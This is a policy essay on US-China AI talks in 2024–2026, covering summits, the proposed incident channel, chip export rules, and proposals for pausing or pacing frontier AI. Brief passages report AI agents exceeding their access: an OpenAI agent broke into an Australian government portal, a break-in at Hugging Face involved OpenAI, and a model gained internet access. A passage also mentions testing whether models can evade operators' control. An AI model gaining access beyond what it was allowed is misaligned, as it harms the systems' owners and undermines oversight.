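In California in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and China's misuse of it, and had said in advance that they would not negotiate over chip controls. The Chinese delegation protested against those controls at the meeting. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

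Biden and Xi achieved more on a narrower question. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on a statement about human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments published. The statement did not define control or provide any way to check it, but it appears to be the only limit on a particular use of AI that both countries have put in writing.

### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Vincent Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials thought the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington therefore has a reason to talk even if it never intends to slow its AI development, though Chinese officials also have reason to be careful about what they disclose.

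The next meeting took place in Manhattan on 19–20 September, as officials prepared for Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue there as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Early that day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi's remarks only partly supported this claim. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes his usual call for human control of AI as showing some openness to setting boundaries.

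The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September, and China published its version the next day. Both announced the dialogue and the incident channel but set no limit on what anyone could build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

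Four days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His statement made it fairly clear that he did not want the talks to lead to joint rules. It did not strictly contradict the agreement, since two governments can exchange information without making rules together.

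Speaking in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out more ambitious aims for the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected it to cover model testing and human command of the technology. He also said the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

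### Shenzhen and the new chip rule

On 16 November, three days before Trump's next meeting with Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese developers had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The new rule requires a licence for such chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

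The rule could slow Chinese AI considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. Dario Amodei had asked for this kind of restriction in his September essay. Whether or not officials got the idea from him, they adopted a measure that holds China back but ignored his call to pace American companies.

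Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the city that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

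After returning to the United States, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These are different commitments, because a drone that picks its own target and destroys one truck would break the first but perhaps not the second, since few people would call that a major operation.

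The two governments' accounts of the autumn's agreements differ in several ways:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Next round of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Safeguards discussed in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Coordination against safety risks, with AI always under human control |
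| Military use | Humans involved, at least in major operations | Not mentioned |

The disagreement over the name is minor, but it calls for caution about the last row. The White House announced that China had accepted Trump's term, yet China's official text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, kept using "AI". American officials may similarly have taken a polite or general remark from Xi about human control as a promise about weapons. Or Xi may have agreed in private and not wanted to publish it. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so the absence of a Chinese text this time is a good reason to treat the military agreement as unconfirmed.

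It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due, and neither government appears to have announced a session since. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count that meeting as the promised exchange. But the presidents also had tariffs, farm goods, Iran and Taiwan to discuss in that hour, which left little time to compare methods of testing models.

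Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. Their known agenda is mostly about trade. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Why the two governments agreed to talk

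Fear of cyberattacks is the explanation with the most direct evidence. American officials told the *Los Angeles Times* in May that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had led both governments to explore talks. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the model about five weeks before the Beijing summit. In Washington, Xi spoke of guarding together against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", but no Chinese official is known to have given the same explanation for the talks. The September texts also do not mention hacking, whereas Trump's domestic order of June, which Mythos clearly influenced, was almost entirely about it.

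The same fear can also strengthen the case for racing. Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

The leaders' wish for stable relations explains more of the pattern. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the AI dialogue integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase Beijing uses for its whole policy towards Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). He also said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The September summit also produced a plan for better crisis communication between the two militaries. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but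 made no new arms-control agreement. Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

The 2024 talks also support this explanation. Biden and Xi agreed to them while repairing relations after the dispute over a Chinese balloon, long before Mythos existed. A wish for calmer relations does not explain why AI was among the subjects in 2026, when the American president was calling its dangers a hoax, but Mythos probably does.

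Trade bargaining clearly shaped how the talks were organised. The Treasury led them for the United States, and China's commerce ministry reported the first session. But there is no sign that either government made concessions on tariffs, chips or rare earths in return for talking about AI. If China had been promised better access to chips, the rule of 16 November would have broken that promise, yet Xi still met Trump three days later. More likely, trade officials were already meeting often and AI was easy to add to their agenda. The AI talks could therefore lapse if the trade truce does.

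Experts had done some preparatory work. For instance, AI was on the agenda of a track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August (Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026)). However, nothing public shows that officials drew on that meeting or on the earlier designs for an incident channel. Experts may have had a better opportunity to influence the talks afterwards. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) described a discussion at Brookings in October, when the governments had not yet said how the talks would work.

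The AI companies' public appeals in September came too late to explain the May agreement, and both governments attacked them. Trump called fears of AI a "sick conspiracy" that helped China, while Beijing suspected a plan to help America. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed that each country saw the other as the problem. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump argued that winning the competition would help deal with the risks (ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The appeals may have made both leaders want something to announce at the summit, but the summit did not produce the slower pace the companies had asked for.

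Public concern is the weakest explanation for the talks. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September found that 55 per cent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, and 73 per cent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Nine days later, Trump rejected joint governance. He sounded slightly softer in November, after his party had lost both houses of Congress, moving from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to "minimum guardrails". He may have been responding to voters, being polite to his host or making a passing remark, and he opposed global rules on the same day.

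The most likely explanation is that Mythos put AI on the agenda of two leaders who were looking for safe subjects to agree on, and that trade officials had meetings where they could deal with it. None of this required either country to build AI more slowly. Campaigners who want to repeat the success should therefore be careful about what they copy, since the same conditions may not lead countries to accept limits on AI.

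### Why crisis channels fail

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call on 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks because it had used force.

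A crisis line between the United States and China can go unanswered even when the equipment works. American officials tend to think such a line matters most when relations are at their worst, while Chinese leaders have treated contact as something they can withhold in protest. A Chinese minister may also be unable to say anything useful until the party leadership has decided on a position, and answering before then is risky for him. An AI channel could fail for the same reasons, however carefully engineers build it.

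The 2015 agreement against hacking for trade secrets failed differently. Xi and President Barack Obama reached it on 25 September, while Washington was threatening sanctions, and also created a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for disputed cases. The security firm FireEye found in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

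A hotline could not have saved that agreement. When one government accused the other of theft and the other denied it, there was no third party that both trusted to examine the evidence. The agreement also set no penalty for cheating, and the trade war left Beijing with less goodwill to lose.

Other channels have worked. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship in the eastern Mediterranean, and aircraft from American carriers flew to its aid. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an intervention in the war. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have run centres that exchange routine notices about missile launches and other military activity. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep sending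 launch notices. China also gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, so it will share such information when it sees a benefit.

### What an AI channel would need

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If it had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an attack by American intelligence.

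To prevent that mistake, OpenAI would have to notice what its agent had done and tell the US government within hours. It might not do so, since it did not publicly admit its part in the Hugging Face break-in until five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The two governments would therefore need to make their companies report such events quickly.

American officials would then have to decide whether the event justified a warning. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose limiting the channel to dangers that require an urgent, large-scale response, which would probably exclude a break-in at a single website. But another government could easily misread a small intrusion into its computers. A lower threshold for anything that enters the other country's official systems would cover such intrusions, but it would also lead to more calls.

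Someone in Beijing would also have to answer the line, so both governments would need duty officers around the clock who understand the technology and may accept a message without first asking their leaders. Receiving a warning should not commit a government to anything. Routine messages, such as monthly tests and notices of planned exercises, would reveal faults in the line and make it a little harder to shut down during a dispute.

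Chinese officials would then have to believe the Americans. "Our AI did it by itself" would be a convenient excuse for a spy agency, and each real accident would make it more convenient. The Americans could support their account with the agent's activity logs, but those might expose how the model works or which software flaws it used. The two sides would need to agree in advance on what evidence to share and how long to withhold details of any unrepaired flaw.

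The public announcements leave all of this open, though officials may be working on it in private. The earliest sign of progress would be each government naming the office that will answer.

### A foundation or a wasted chance

Supporters of the September agreement think that small working arrangements can outlast the friendship between two presidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on officials, military contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The November chip rule caused a serious dispute but did not stop the AI talks in Shenzhen. The talks have not faced a crisis over Taiwan. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting moves straight from AI to a request that Washington avoid major disruptions over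 the island.

Jeffrey Prescott, who worked on foreign policy under Obama and Biden, thinks the Washington summit was a wasted opportunity, and there is a good case for this. Xi had said in public that AI must stay under human control, so a joint sentence to that effect would have required no concession from him. Biden had obtained one on nuclear weapons in 2024, when there was far less personal warmth between the leaders. Trump could also have asked for a date by which technical experts would meet. He did not want new guardrails, so the obstacle to a stronger statement in Washington was at least partly American.

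It is less certain that Beijing would have accepted anything that slowed its companies. Xi did not propose any such limit at the three summits, and an American request for a slowdown, two weeks after Amodei's essay, could have looked like the containment plan Chinese newspapers were describing. The opportunity Trump missed was probably to secure a firmer promise to talk or a joint principle, rather than a limit on development.

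Calling the incident channel a "foundation" also overstates what such channels have achieved in the past. The hotline between Washington and Moscow preceded the Partial Test Ban Treaty but did not produce it, since the test-ban talks had begun years earlier. The United States and China have had hotlines for nearly three decades without signing an arms-control treaty with each other. Given that record, the incident channel could reduce the risk of misunderstanding for many years and never lead to restraint. The two governments would have to negotiate restraint separately, and neither has yet agreed to begin.

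## Small steps, a large agreement, or one country going first

Advocates who want the United States and China to go beyond an incident channel disagree about what to ask for next. The least demanding proposal would have each country improve its own safety work and exchange findings with the other. The most demanding would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, perhaps for decades. Others want the United States to slow down first and then invite China to follow. These proposals differ at least as much in the political work they require as in their technical terms.

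### Safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would regulate and test its own systems because it thought its security required this, whatever the other did. Officials and experts would also meet to exchange warnings and methods, such as ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators' control.

Such exchanges could help a rival build better AI, because learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to create it. Sheehan would share a technique only if it did far more for safety than for capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a method that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement. If an exchange seemed too risky, they could discuss general approaches to testing instead.

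The approach does not depend on trust. American officials could not take China's word that it was serious about a risk, but a long conversation would often reveal whether their Chinese counterparts had thought hard about that risk. This helps a little with the assurance problem, because a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume there are none. The conversation would not show whether the rival was holding anything back.

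Safety in parallel needs little political work, since no legislature has to vote and neither leader has to give anything up. But it relies on each government wanting safety for its own reasons, and in a close race, governments acting out of self-interest tend to be less cautious than they would be if they decided together. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

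### A halt led by two governments

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that governments should prevent it until somebody does. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* adds that American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve these smaller runs. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the proposed maximum. People could keep using existing models.

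To enforce the limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it at a monitored site. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in under three hours, while 16 would take two years. Inspectors would therefore start with the largest data centres on the first day and finish with the smallest clusters in the second year. They could use satellite images, electricity records, chipmakers' sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

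Scher and colleagues would also have the treaty ban research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI. Better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21, too few to require permission. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could track them through interviews and intelligence work.

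The United States and China would run the treaty's council and decide by consensus. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway. A US president who signed would therefore be accepting that China might one day be entitled to bomb an American data centre.

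MIRI thinks the political will for this could appear suddenly, after a near miss, through a surge of public support, or once policymakers understand the danger. *The Coalition* compares the treaty to alliances between enemies, such as the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists during the war with Japan. Those allies faced an enemy that had already invaded, whereas with superintelligence each government may still see the other as the threat and AI as the best weapon against it. MIRI concedes that AI is not an external enemy in the same way.

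Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could reach the treaty in stages. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but the two governments have not completed the first stage.

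### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasting group, which also published *AI 2027*, calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, explains the terms. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides' auditors could enter. They would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI development at roughly the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

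Plan A does not recommend an indefinite halt, because it predicts that one would collapse. It assumes that each country might hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project with so few would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Its goal is to finish the safety work before then.

| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | No training run above 10^24 operations | A shared ceiling that both countries raise together |
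| Research | A ban on work that advances general-purpose AI | Companies publish how they train their models |
| Chips | Monitored sites for all but very small clusters | Audited data centres for about 99% of computing power |
| If the agreement breaks down | Sanctions, then possible attacks on the offender's facilities | Destruction of the data centres built since the deal |
| Duration | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades | Until about 2040, or longer if safety research needs it |

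Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the plan with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. It would be much harder to persuade voters to accept the social changes. Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans would still have jobs. The government would support everyone else with a dividend.

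In the scenario, political will comes from a series of alarms like the one over Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, adds that AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and that the winner acts in 2029. China accepts because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But Plan A assumes that American leaders choose wisely, and tries to predict behaviour only for other countries. It therefore offers a reason for China to agree without explaining how a president would overcome the companies and officials who want to win.

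Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, considers this the central flaw. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, which makes it attractive in Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would have the opposite problem. Better inspections cannot settle that dispute, because it is about how much of its lead the United States would give up. He also notes that much of the monitoring technology does not exist yet, while the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

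*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. It is unclear what would happen if the United States wanted to raise the ceiling and China refused. Under MIRI's treaty, however, either country could block a change, and the limit would stay where it was.

Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposed agreement happening at 5–20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, or 3–15 per cent, according to Friedman. Friedman reports that it also gives a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo thinks the agreement would still carry about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe, but that every alternative is worse.

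### Going first

By July Kokotajlo preferred a different order. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Congress could, for example, require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. The United States could start without foreign consent, but supporters would have to win the domestic argument about China before they knew how Beijing would respond.

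Kokotajlo argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. This is compatible with Scher and colleagues' estimate that a lone American pause would gain about six months. Chinese companies might reach the frontier in that time by copying American work, then advance slowly because they would have fewer chips and nobody left to copy. Nobody knows how slowly, so a president who went first would be taking a risk. Congress could reduce that risk by making the American limit expire unless China adopted a similar one by a fixed date.

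A unilateral step has worked between nuclear powers. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. A failed coup in Moscow had just made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet weapons, and the American weapons were no longer much needed as Soviet troops left eastern Europe. An earlier unilateral step had failed. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, but Reagan did not follow because he wanted to keep testing. Frontier AI looks more like nuclear testing in 1985 than short-range weapons in 1991, because the great powers still want it.

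AI companies have taken the first unilateral steps, with temporary slowdowns in the summer of 2026. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that these were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, not necessarily an immediate slowdown.

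Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed in September, calling on companies to pace their work. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Both companies went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also called for compulsory government testing and a law to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. But he still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

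OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that companies could easily game such a measure. Both companies favour limits but have yet to agree on what to measure.

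These steps gain very little time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay at one company does not stop its competitors, and Anthropic itself continued smaller-scale research.

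Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but both are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

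In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

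A company's delay might still matter as a signal because it costs money. But the November essay again combined pacing with chip controls, which had angered Beijing in September. The November essay supports three bills on the subject, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Pressure from other countries

Smaller powers have started to organise without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google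 and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Guterres's deadline is similar to one set during the campaign against landmines. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, was frustrated by slow talks that needed every country's consent. He invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. Campaigners had already drawn public attention to the injuries these mines caused. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and withdrew from the talks when other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

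The treaty influenced some countries that stayed outside it. In the two decades after 1997, American forces are known to have used only one anti-personnel mine, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Barack Obama limited American use of these mines to Korea. But the norm against mines weakened when countries felt threatened. Russia laid mines across Ukraine, the United States agreed in 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty.

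A similar treaty on superintelligence would face two further problems. A ban among countries that do not build frontier AI would leave the danger almost unchanged, whereas countries that gave up mines made their own fields safer whatever the great powers did. Both great powers also consider AI essential, while mines were a minor weapon that the United States could replace with others. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* argues that solving the hard problems of overseeing AI will require both powers.

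Some smaller powers have leverage that the landmine campaigners lacked. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC, in Taiwan, needs to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could together slow AI development in both great powers. So far they have mostly used this leverage to support the United States. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines from China since 2019, largely at American request, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. A coalition is more likely to help enforce an agreement between the great powers than to force them into one.

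### The Baruch Plan and the long road from the test ban

Nuclear diplomacy offers evidence on both large agreements and small steps, and the large proposal came first. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added a requirement that countries breaking the rules be punished, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment.

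Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko countered that countries should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

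Baruch's terms made refusal easier, but more modest ones would probably have failed too. *Stalin and the Bomb* (David Holloway, 1994) describes how Stalin had already ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The plan did leave some useful ideas behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, is a much weaker version of the original proposal, since it inspects nuclear sites but does not own them.

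The small steps began with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A dispute over inspections blocked a complete ban, though by then it had narrowed to how many to allow. The Soviet Union would accept up to three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972. The two countries did not agree to deep cuts in their long-range weapons until 1991.

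People who favour small steps can point to this sequence, in which each agreement gave officials experience and made the next less strange. But the same years could also support the fear that small steps use up the political moment. Public protest faded once tests moved underground and fallout declined. Meanwhile, the world's stockpile of warheads roughly doubled, to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. Governments did not sign a complete test ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls mentioning the slow progress after the Cuban missile crisis to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

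The ozone treaties moved much faster. In 1985 governments agreed only to cooperate on research, and two years later they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone. Between the two agreements, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and companies were developing substitutes. The first agreement did not produce the new evidence, but it gave negotiators a place to act on it.

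Whether small steps are enough for AI depends partly on how much time there is. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, the nine years that passed between the test ban and the first missile limits would be far too slow a pace for AI, though it might be fast enough if automation came 15 years later than he expects. Small steps are also more useful if they build something that a later limit would need. A joint trial of data-centre monitoring would produce equipment and trained inspectors, while another declaration about human control would not.

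### Does a large request help or hurt?

Supporters of MIRI's treaty and Plan A hope that a detailed proposal will make limits easier to imagine and be ready when a crisis comes. Kingdon's work on policy windows supports the second hope, but the best evidence on the first is less encouraging. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described animal-rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. Moderate groups gained support when a more extreme group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical aims did not have this effect. A demand for a worldwide halt may therefore do little to make a smaller step, such as a hotline, look moderate, though officials may react differently from people in an online experiment.

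There is also little sign that the demand has discredited its sponsors with people who were open to persuasion. The reactions to Plan A that Mowshowitz collected depended largely on what people already expected from AI. The journalist Timothy Lee found the whole scenario implausible. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who doubted that AI could improve itself so fast, called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of it but liked its openness about research. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted it would work but thought trying it might convince leaders to choose a full shutdown. Most of these people follow AI closely, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a senator's staff would respond.

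Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who expect different futures could agree now on which events would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Sceptics could accept because they do not expect those events to happen. Mowshowitz replies that nobody can make such a promise binding, and that people have ignored many supposed red lines before. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore, although Congress could repeal it.

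A large request can do more harm when the person making it also needs support for smaller ones. An official who proposes shared testing may lose support if opponents can say that her real aim is to stop AI altogether. This is a reason for different organisations to make the large and small requests, and for those that want a halt to say so openly.

### Chips for safety

China wants advanced American chips, and the United States could offer them in return for commitments on safety. Sheehan opposes this. He argues that safety is a complex problem that keeps changing, so a government that worked on it only as a concession would do it badly. He thinks Washington should walk away if chips are all Beijing wants. Bargaining could also lead Beijing to delay precautions it would otherwise take, in the hope of getting chips in return. And giving China more chips would shrink the lead that Amodei thinks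 makes an American slowdown possible.

On the other side, Friedman thinks conditional relief from export controls is worthwhile. Chips are also one of the few things Washington can offer that Beijing clearly values, and offering them would weaken the suspicion that safety is an excuse for containment. The United States has already traded them for much less. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Legal sales also leave records, unlike smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and inspectors would have to find every large group of them before a limit on training could work.

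The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran suggests what such a trade can achieve. In return for sanctions relief, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying, although it had agreed under pressure. The agreement's weak point was political, and the United States left it in 2018. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they could not have measured Iran's sincerity. Sheehan's objection is therefore convincing against rewarding China for "doing more on safety", but weaker against rewarding it for something inspectors can check, such as the size of training runs or access to a data centre.

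Renting chips to Chinese companies might suit this better than selling them. Under its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, Washington could grant licences to Chinese companies that accepted monitoring and a limit on training, and withdraw a company's licence if it cheated. A chip that Nvidia has shipped to Shanghai is much harder to take back. Chinese leaders who want technological independence might refuse because Washington could cut off access, or accept only until their own chipmakers caught up.

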